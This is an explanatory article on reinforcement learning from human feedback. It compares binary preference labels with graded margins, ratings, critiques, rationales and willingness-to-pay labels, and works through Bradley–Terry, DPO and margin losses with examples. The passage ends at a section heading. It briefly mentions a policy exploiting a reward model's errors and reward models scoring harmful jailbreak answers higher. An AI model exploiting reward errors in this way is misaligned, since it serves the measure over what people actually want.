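# What richer feedback formats add beyond binary preference comparisons

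## What a binary comparison records and what richer feedback adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers of language models rely on it because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. The usual judgement is a binary comparison, a label that records only which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator prefers. Annotators generally know more than this, and could also say how much better the preferred response is, score each response separately, describe what is wrong with one of them, or explain their choice. Each addition takes annotators' time and needs its own method for turning it into a training signal, so developers need to know what it adds.

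### How comparisons train a model

Most later work builds on the recipe OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a model built to continue text, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the recipe's three steps. In the first, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. In the second, the contractors compared the model's outputs, and OpenAI used their comparisons, on about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.

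The last step was reinforcement learning. The language model being trained (the "policy") wrote responses to more prompts, the reward model scored each one, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for diverging from the starting model limited how far the policy could exploit the reward model's errors. The reward model replaced the annotators at this stage, so any error in what it learned from their labels passed into the policy.

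What connects the labels to the numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 2, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88, so the model predicts that about seven in eight annotators will choose A. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the point difference between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. On that scale, a reward gap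 of 2 is about 350 points.

Training runs the formula backwards. The labels are known and the rewards are not, so the training algorithm looks for rewards under which the observed labels are as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model scores the response the annotator chose 2 points higher than the one they rejected, the loss is about 0.13 and the model changes little. If it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is much larger. The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would leave them unchanged.

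The model assigns a probability to each choice, so it allows for disagreement between annotators, which is common. If every pair had a reward gap of 2, two annotators working independently would make the same choice about 79% of the time. The contractors who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with one another 73% of the time.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the penalty on drift. Once that penalty is in place, the best possible policy for a given reward has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Turned around, this gives the reward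 in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the starting model. For two responses to the same prompt, the last term cancels, and the remaining terms go directly into the Bradley–Terry loss. DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but it uses the same labels and makes the same assumption about them, so both methods lack the information that a binary comparison leaves out.

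### Why comparisons became standard

Speed was one reason for using binary comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by showing people two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which they preferred. Contractors answered in three to five seconds on average. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, collected in under an hour, though nobody had written a reward function for backflips.

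The other reason is that a comparison needs no shared scale. One annotator's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3, and the same annotator may grow stricter over an afternoon. Someone choosing between two responses only has to judge them against each other. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also ran a test that removed human inconsistency by using true scores from the simulator. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons still worked much better than one that learned to predict the scores, probably because the size of the scores varied so much. On the Atari games, where they had reduced the scores to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither approach won consistently.

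The argument that binary comparisons are faster is weaker for language models than for two-second clips. After reading two long answers, an annotator needs little extra effort to tick "much better" instead of "better". Developers often do collect the extra information. OpenAI had contractors rate overall quality from 1 to 7, but trained the reward model only on rankings. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators commonly mark their preference on a graded scale, and that the most common practice is then to reduce it to chosen and rejected.

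### One pair in every format

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Response A is one sentence: three to four days, provided the rice went into the fridge within two hours of cooking. Response B is five times as long, with headings and bullet points on cooling, containers and reheating. It reads well, and it gives the storage time as up to ten days, which is unsafe. An annotator who prefers A could record that judgement in any of these ways:

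| Format | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Binary comparison | A is better. |
| Graded margin | A is much better. |
| Rating | A: 4 out of 5. B: 1 out of 5. |
| Critique of B | "Ten days is unsafe. Bacteria can survive cooking and multiply in stored rice. Change the limit to three or four days; the advice on containers is fine." |
| Rationale for choosing A | "A's storage time is safe and B's could make someone ill. B is better laid out, but that doesn't make up for it." |

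*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that Nvidia released, in which annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The same annotators then said which response was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. They could not call a tie, and could refuse to choose only when both responses were too bad to be worth comparing.

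A graded margin can record differences that subtracting one rating from another, such as the 4 and 1 in the table, would miss. In the Nvidia data, the correlation between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90, but annotators still showed a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. A five-point scale is coarse, and two responses that both deserve a 3 can differ in ways that only show up side by side. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also tried converting ratings into preferences, and in their early experiments reward models trained on the result did comparatively poorly. Ratings, however, show how good each response is, which a margin does not. "A is much better" could mean that A is excellent and B mediocre, or that A is mediocre and B dangerous.

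The two written formats are also easy to confuse. In a critique, an annotator assesses a single response, with no need for a comparison, and is usually specific enough for someone to act on the feedback, as with the corrected figure here. In a rationale, the annotator explains what decided their choice between responses. This can show that safety outweighed layout, which a list of B's faults would not reveal by itself. An annotator can also criticise the response they prefer (A might have mentioned reheating) without that criticism having any bearing on why they prefer it.

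Papers use these terms loosely. The annotators' "justifications" in the Nvidia dataset are rationales. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses "critique" for any direct judgement of a single piece of behaviour, often just a mark of good or bad without words. Many papers on language models also use "critique" for a written comparison of both responses.

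Many datasets contain feedback written by language models, which can produce a fluent critique of B in seconds. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a preference label at a dollar or more from a person, sometimes above ten, and less than a cent from a model. As a rule of thumb, he describes human data as noisy but not very biased, and model-written data as consistent but with systematic errors that a developer may not notice until they appear in the trained model. When Nvidia released its dataset in 2024, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues knew of no earlier open, general-purpose preference dataset with reasons written by people. Results obtained with model-written critiques are evidence about what written feedback can do in training, but not necessarily about human reasons, since the model may have explained a preference that no person held for that reason.

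### Reward models that write

The reward model described so far turns a response into a number and cannot directly use written feedback. A generative reward model is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses, writes an assessment, and ends with a verdict such as "A". *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train one by reinforcement learning. Developers have the model write several assessments of the same pair and give each a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if not. The algorithm then makes the assessments that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

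This is outcome-only training, because the reward depends on the verdict and not the reasons. A generative reward model could write that A is better because it is brief, without accounting for the ten days, and still receive the full reward. So a model can produce reasons without having learned from anyone's reasons. To learn from people's reasons, it needs a training signal that includes text from annotators, or at least something derived from it.

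### Richness against efficiency

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) surveys what can go wrong with RLHF. It describes a tradeoff between how much a type of feedback conveys and how efficiently people can give it and developers can use it. The survey classes this tradeoff as fundamental, meaning that better engineering within RLHF can ease it but not remove it.

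A binary comparison carries at most one bit of information. A margin with three strengths in each direction has six possible values, or at most 2.6 bits, and two ratings on a five-point scale carry at most 4.6. Real labels carry much less because annotators are inconsistent and some values are much more common than others. A written sentence has no comparable limit. Kaufmann and colleagues consider low information per label the main drawback of comparisons. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of how preferences vary between media, makes the narrower criticism that binary labels discard the strength of a preference. Preference order alone may not be enough to find the best policy, even with unlimited labels.

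Feedback that carries more information is also harder to collect or interpret. According to Casper and colleagues, scores convey more than comparisons but demand more mental effort, vary more between annotators and are often poorly calibrated. Adding a strength to a comparison, such as with a slider, avoids some of these problems, but the training method then needs a more elaborate model of how each annotator uses the slider. Asking people to correct a response takes still more work, and the result depends on their skill. Language conveys the most per judgement, but it shifts the difficulty from the annotator to the developer, who has to infer a reward from sentences that are imprecise and whose meaning varies between cultures. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) likewise places binary comparisons, which are easy to give but limited, at the opposite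 end of a spectrum from language, which is rich but vague. It proposes collecting both, so that the comparison shows which response is preferred and the rationale explains why.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues wrote that nobody had applied the techniques for inferring rewards from language to large language models, but that is no longer true. The Nvidia team trained reward models on annotators' written reasons in 2024, and Wang, Wang and colleagues have since used human critiques as part of the reward for generative reward models. The obstacle they report is that human critiques are expensive, good ones are hard to get, and most existing datasets have none.

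Three possible gains could justify the expense. One is sample efficiency, meaning how good a model becomes for a given number of annotated examples, or for a given amount of annotation time or money. If "much better" or a sentence about storage times gives the reward model more information than "A" does, a developer could manage with fewer labels. This saves time or money only if each richer label takes less of it than the labels it replaces.

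Richer feedback can also make mistakes easier to catch. If a tired annotator clicks on B by accident, the binary label looks like any other, but a written comment that B's figure could make someone ill would contradict it. However, richer feedback also gives people more to get wrong, and a careless margin or an invented reason may do harm that a binary label would not.

The last is learning what people value instead of a surface feature, a property that goes with preferred responses in the data but isn't why people prefer them. The label "A is better" fits a preference for safe advice and a preference for short answers equally well, so a reward model could learn to prefer short answers. If the better responses in a dataset happened to be longer, a reward model that learned to prefer length would favour B. The rationale gives the storage time as the reason and discounts the layout, so it could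 rule out both mistakes if the training method makes the reward model use it.

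## Why strength of preference matters as well as order

A binary comparison provides ordinal information, which ranks two responses without measuring how much better one is. Cardinal information includes the size of the difference, so it can show that one improvement is worth five times as much as another. Order is enough for choosing the better of two answers to one question. Training is harder because the same model has to answer every question, and a change that improves some answers can make others worse.

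*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that developers need cardinal information to decide which of these changes to make. It proves that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always select the model the developer would most prefer.

### The impossibility argument

Whitfill and Slocum assume a single developer with consistent preferences between whole models, so their result doesn't depend on people disagreeing. The developer's preferences between responses follow from those between models. One response is better than another if replacing the second with the first, and changing nothing else, gives a better model.

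A network has limited capacity, and training penalises it for moving far from the starting model, so the developer can't get the best answer to every prompt and has to give up some improvements to make others. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO training run, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it had started. Ordinal labels would be enough if the developer could choose the answer to each prompt separately.

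Binary labels show which answer is better on each prompt, but not how much the prompts matter relative to one another. Two developers could therefore agree on every comparison and still want different models. Their datasets would be identical, so any algorithm would select the same model for both, and at least one developer would get the wrong model.

In symbols, let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that training could produce, $\succsim$ the developer's preference between models, and $\succsim_x$ the resulting preference between responses to prompt $x$. An ordinal dataset of $N$ comparisons is

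$$D = \{(x_i,\; y_i,\; y_i',\; \mathbb{1}[y_i \succsim_{x_i} y_i'])\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

where the last entry is 1 if $y_i$ is at least as good as $y_i'$ and 0 if it isn't. The theorem is that no algorithm $f$ satisfies

$$f(D, \mathcal{F}) \succsim \pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \mathcal{F}$$

for every possible $\mathcal{F}$ and every possible $\succsim$. This holds for any $N$, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

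Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with three prompts. On one, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100. On the other two, model B is slightly better, in spelling or style for example, and each gain is worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is the better model by 100 to 0.4. If another developer were building a tool for writing fiction and valued the medical correction at only 0.3 and the other gains the same as before, B would be the better model by 0.4 to 0.3.

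| Prompt | Better answer | Value to the first developer | Value to the second developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.3 |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Better model overall | | A | B |

Binary labels record only the "Better answer" column, which is the same for both developers. An algorithm that counted wins would be right for the second developer but badly wrong for the first.

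Adding up the values takes a further assumption, that how much an improvement on one prompt is worth doesn't depend on the model's other answers. Under that assumption, the value of a model is

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Some priorities can't always be judged one case at a time. Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that equal treatment and proportionality are global, because what they require in one case can depend on what happens in others. If a developer wants a chatbot to give tenants and landlords equally good legal advice, the value of improving its advice to landlords depends on how well it advises tenants. Scoring each improvement separately would miss this dependence too.

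The formula also shows that adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change which model is best, nor does doubling every reward on every prompt. Doubling the rewards on only one prompt can change which model is best, because it gives that prompt more weight relative to the others. Binary labels don't determine how large one prompt's rewards are relative to another's.

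The order of responses is enough when a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several finished answers to one prompt, but the sizes of the improvements also matter when training trades one prompt against another. For example, shrinking the 100 in the table to 0.3 keeps all the improvements in the same order but makes B the better model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to preserve order, since its purpose is to identify good responses. Their argument holds for the first use but not the second.

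Strength of preference can also matter within a single prompt, since a language model gives different answers to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of a choice between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. Knowing only that good is better than mediocre and mediocre is better than catastrophic isn't enough to choose between the two actions.

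### Whether choice frequencies already show strength

The main reply is that reward models trained on binary labels do learn how much better one response is than another. The theorem treats each label as a fixed fact about which response is better, whereas the Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of the reward gap from how often people choose each response.

For one person whose choices really do follow the model, this works. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that many repeated comparisons of each pair would recover that person's utilities (how much each option is worth to them) up to an added constant, which is enough to find the best option. The unit of measurement remains unknown. If $u$ stands for utility and $\tau$ for the amount of noise in people's choices, then

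$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau}$$

Multiplying the utilities and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, as *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains in a discussion of personalised models. This is harmless if the noise scale $\tau$ is the same for every prompt, since only relative sizes matter. If some differences in utility are easier to see than others, the model measures them in different units.

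Whitfill and Slocum's counterexample can be understood this way. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to an otherwise identical one with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the preferences are equally frequent, the Bradley–Terry model assigns the same importance to both corrections. Suppose the spelling correction is worth 0.2 with noise of 0.04, and the medical correction is worth 100 with noise of 20. The ratio of value to noise is 5 in both cases, so people would choose the better response 99.3% of the time.

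Even if noise were equal on every prompt, binary comparisons couldn't measure very large gaps between responses. If the better response won 55% of comparisons at a gap of 0.2, the worse response would win about once in $10^{43}$ comparisons at a gap of 100. No dataset could be large enough to distinguish that from a gap of 50.

How often people prefer one response to another can also make a large difference in quality look small. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hard to notice. A fluent answer with a subtle but serious error might win half its comparisons against a correct one, and the Bradley–Terry model would then give them equal scores. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't generally separate how much better a response is from how much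 attention people paid to the difference.

Uneven attention can even reverse the order. In one of Xing's examples, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but people notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the others. At one setting, they choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is correct in each comparison, but no set of rewards fits all three figures, because if A beats B and B beats C by those amounts, A should beat C about 92% of the time. Training then produces the closest fit, which here ranks B above A. Pukdee and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training produces the closest fit in general. Xing found inconsistencies of this kind, larger than chance would explain, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers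 from two anonymous models.

The frequencies are also hard to observe. In the Chatbot Arena data that Sun and colleagues describe, each of the 130 models had taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, annotators usually compare each response only once. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that nobody can recover how often people would choose it, which is true of any one pair taken alone. But a reward model can estimate this better by learning from similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way can learn the choice probabilities, given enough data and a sufficiently smooth reward function. However, their derivation of the Bradley–Terry model assumes that annotators' errors have the same spread for every prompt and response, and the spelling and medical examples cast doubt on that assumption.

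### Labels from people who disagree

Datasets usually combine labels from many people, which loses more of the information about strength. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when something that affects the labels, such as who the annotator was, isn't available to the reward model. They proved that if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, Bradley–Terry training ranks the options by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores an option by its average chance of winning a comparison:

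$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options, and an option's comparison with itself counts as one half. One of their proofs uses three options:

| Option | Value to different people | Mean value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
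| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Option a has more than twice the mean value of b, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. The reward model would still rank b first, because b beats c 90% of the time and a win for an option valued at 10 counts no more than any other win.

A better algorithm can't always fix this. A change is good on average if half of the annotators gain 3 and half lose 1, and bad on average if half gain 1 and half lose 3. The labels split evenly in both cases, so an algorithm can't tell them apart from the labels alone. The same problem could affect a chatbot for college applicants, another example from the same paper. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. A minority needs the information badly, but each of their votes counts the same as anyone else's.

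Pooling is often harmless. If people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every option, and that distribution isn't too unusual, the Borda count and the mean value give the same order. The mean also isn't always a better guide than the Borda count, because people with the most extreme preferences have great influence on it. But if the mean is the goal, a model trained to predict people's numerical values would recover it, while one trained on binary labels may not.

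Gölz and colleagues calculated how much value this can cost. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with sensitivity $\beta$ to differences in utility. If each person makes one comparison, then with enough options no method can guarantee that the best option has less than

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

times the average utility of the one it selects. For $\beta = 5$, that is about 2.5 times. The worst case has a small minority that values one option very highly and a large majority that slightly prefers the others, balanced so that every comparison splits evenly. Ordinary RLHF has a worse guarantee. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to hold its own against any rival in head-to-head comparisons, achieves the best guarantee possible. The choice of algorithm therefore matters,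 but some of the loss comes from the labels.

Binary labels can at least reveal that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of values for each response instead of one number, using Anthropic data in which some labels reflected helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of these prompts. Using the new models and scoring each response near the bottom of its range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This method penalises responses that annotators disagree about, but it doesn't measure how strongly any of them feel.

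### Asking what an improvement is worth

To collect cardinal labels, Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a method from economics. Annotators ranked two responses and then stated their willingness to pay, the most they would happily spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that stating a sum made each example take roughly 6 to 10% longer.

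If $w$ is the sum for moving from response $y$ to a better response $y'$, the reward model minimises the squared error

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

added up over the dataset. The equivalent for DPO, which they call Cardinal DPO, replaces the rewards with the policy's log-probability ratios:

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - w\right)^2$$

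Two labels from the dataset show what this changes. One labeller valued an improvement at 6.34, where the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. Another improvement, between two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family", received 0.13. Suppose the reward model currently puts a gap of 1 between the responses in each pair. The Bradley–Terry loss would widen both gaps with equal force. The squared error widens the first gap strongly and narrows the second, because a gap of 1 overstates a difference worth 0.13. (Verbal grades such as "slightly better" need other losses, since they don't show how many small improvements equal a large one.)

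Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data this method always selects the best available model, provided that the sums measure true differences in value. That condition is hard to meet, since the labellers only stated the sums and never paid them, although Whitfill and Slocum cite economic research that found no major difference between stated and paid sums. Exaggerating every sum by the same factor would not affect which model is selected, but exaggerating more for some kinds of improvement would do harm. For instance, labellers might name large sums for safety because it seems the responsible answer.

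The proof also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that 5 dollars is worth five times as much as 1 dollar. This is reasonable for small sums, but what someone would pay to avoid dangerous advice depends on what they can afford. Some labels give the improvement's value relative to a reference improvement, which is set at 1, rather than in dollars. The published dataset combines both kinds of label.

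To make the labellers' values comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's values by that person's standard deviation. For one person, this only changes the units. Across several people, it assumes that they all saw equally important differences on average. It would shrink the values of a labeller who happened to receive more of the serious cases. Each training example had only one labeller, so differences between people can't average out within an example. On a small separate set, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

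### What changed in training

Whitfill and Slocum first checked whether willingness-to-pay labels contained information that binary labels lacked. On held-out examples, the reward gaps learned by Cardinal DPO had a 56% lower squared error than those learned by DPO. But this error measures the distance from willingness-to-pay labels, which Cardinal DPO is trained to reduce. A model could also lower it by getting the typical size of a gap right, without learning which gaps are large. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the willingness-to-pay amounts don't follow the logistic distribution that the Bradley–Terry model implies. This evidence is weak, because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in each comparison but assumes nothing about how the true gaps vary from pair to pair.

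Their most direct test of the theorem used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers compared the responses, priced each improvement, and then said which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. (These total more than 100% because labellers rated some pairs of models as equally good.) So binary labels usually led to the right model, even though they can't guarantee it. The size of the advantage is uncertain, since Whitfill and Slocum tried several versions of this experiment in a pilot and expanded one that looked promising. Labellers who had just priced three improvements may also have added up those prices when asked for an overall preference, which would favour Cardinal DPO.

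A second experiment used labels simulated by an existing reward model instead of human labels. DPO used only which response scored higher, while Cardinal DPO used the exact difference in scores. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. The labels contained no human error, so the result shows what perfect cardinal labels could add.

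In the last experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the real labels:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the improvement is mainly one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
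| Same, where the improvement is mainly one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The theory predicts this pattern. Cardinal DPO wins about as many comparisons overall as DPO but more of the important ones, and loses some accuracy on style. The importance ratings are useful evidence because they came from a separate model rather than from the training labels. However, guessing between two responses would score 50%, so neither method had learned much about the labellers' preferences. The 55% relative gain on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, is a gain of 2.1 percentage points, reported without error bars. Cardinal DPO's score on the first measure ranged from 34% to 65% depending on the strength of the penalty on drift. It matched or beat DPO on that measure and both weighted measures at all three penalty settings, so the direction of the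 effect is better supported than its size. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

### Learning strength without asking for it

A developer could instead ask the same person to compare the same pair several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, explain why single answers are not enough when people's preferences differ. Suppose that 30% of people gain 1 unit of utility from choosing A over B, 70% lose 0.3, and the sensitivity of their choices to these differences is 5. A is better by 0.09 on average, but it would win only about 43% of comparisons. Repeated answers show how consistently each person chooses, and therefore how strongly they feel. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average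 utility between two models. Their proof assumes that each answer is independent of the last, which wouldn't hold for someone who remembers what they said. Repeats are also scarce in existing data. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each.

Repeated labels from the same annotators can also help explain disagreement. If a pair's labels split evenly, annotators may be choosing almost at random, they may belong to two groups with firm and opposite views, or they may see no difference and have to pick something. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous binary labels can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same annotators again reveals the two groups, because their members repeat their answers, and letting annotators abstain reveals when they see no difference.

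Kaufmann and colleagues infer strength from how long annotators take, since people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. Their method, ResponseRank, ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster comparisons larger reward gaps. In tests with simulated response times, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83% of the data. But people can spot a spelling slip quickly and may take longer to find a dangerous error, so response times, like choice frequencies, could reflect how easy a difference is to notice rather than how much it matters.

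## How graded margins are used to train a reward model

The simplest way to measure the strength of a preference is to ask annotators for a grade such as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Grades are less precise than sums of money, and the Bradley–Terry loss has no term for them. Researchers have modified the loss in several ways to include them, each based on a different assumption about what annotators mean by a grade.

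### Margins, weights and soft labels

The best-known change comes from Meta. *Llama 2* (2023), the company's report on a family of open language models, describes how annotators marked their chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta turned each grade into a number $m$, the margin, and subtracted it inside the logistic function:

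$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(s - m), \qquad s = r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$$

Here $s$ is the gap that the reward model predicts. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If a dataset has ratings instead of grades, the margin can be the difference between the two ratings. In Lambert's example, ratings of 5 and 2 produce a margin of 3.

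The ordinary loss depends on the probability that an annotator with noisy perception sees the chosen response as better. The margin changes this to the probability that the annotator sees it as better by more than $m$, so "much better" means a perceived difference above 3. This doesn't fully explain how people pick grades, because a perceived difference of 5 is above every margin and so fits "slightly better" as well as "much better". Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) also point out, in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, that positive margins leave out perceived differences close to zero.

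Wang and colleagues, the Nvidia team behind HelpSteer2-Preference, instead multiplied the ordinary loss by the grade:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(s)$$

When grades run from 1 to 3, a "much better" label has the same effect as three identical binary labels. This assumes that strong preferences deserve more weight, but the formula does not require a larger gap between the rewards in those pairs.

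Soft labels turn the grade into a probability $p$ that the chosen response really is the better one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(s) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-s)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares these losses and gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of $p$ for four grades. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(s) = p$, so each grade has a target gap, from 2.94 for the strongest down to 0.62 for the weakest. This treats strength as confidence, so the soft label still represents doubt when an annotator is certain that one answer is slightly better.

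*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) adds a margin to DPO because the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of a preference but not how strong it is. Khorasani and colleagues tested a version that uses the margin loss, with $s$ the same difference in log-probability ratios as in Cardinal DPO. They used an offset of 0.75 per grade and a $\beta$ of 0.05. To reach the offset for the top grade, the policy has to raise the log-probability of the chosen response by 45 relative to that of the rejected one. Long responses can achieve this increase more easily than short ones because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens.

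Suppose an annotator calls A much better than B. The table shows each loss when the reward model scores A higher by 1, which is the right order but a small gap, and when it scores B higher by 3. The "push" is how fast the loss falls as A's lead grows, which determines how strongly training raises A's reward relative to B's.

| Loss, for the top grade | Loss at a gap of 1 | Loss at a gap of −3 | Push at 1 | Push at −3 | Push at 5 |
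|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.31 | 3.05 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Margin ($m = 3$) | 2.13 | 6.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Scaled ($m = 3$) | 0.94 | 9.15 | 0.81 | 2.86 | 0.02 |
| Soft label ($p = 0.95$) | 0.36 | 2.90 | 0.22 | 0.90 | −0.04 |

The margin loss mainly penalises gaps that are too small for the grade. At a gap of 1 the order is already right, but the margin makes the gradient more than three times as large. If the order is wrong, the margin makes little difference, because the gradient can never exceed 1. The scaled loss triples the gradient everywhere, so it penalises confident mistakes about strong preferences most. At a gap of 5 the scaled loss has almost no gradient, while the soft label pulls the gap back towards 2.94.

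Neither the margin loss nor the scaled loss sets an upper limit on the gap. If an annotator calls A only slightly better, both losses are still close to zero at a predicted gap of 10. Disagreement among annotators about similar pairs keeps such gaps small, just as it does with binary labels.

When annotators disagree, the grades affect which response scores higher. Suppose half the annotators rate A much better and the other half rate B slightly better. Binary labels would give the two responses the same score. A would score higher by 1.0 with the margin loss, 1.1 with the scaled loss and 0.4 with soft labels. These losses can therefore favor a change that helps half of people a lot and bothers the other half a little, as long as both halves use the grades the same way.

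### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

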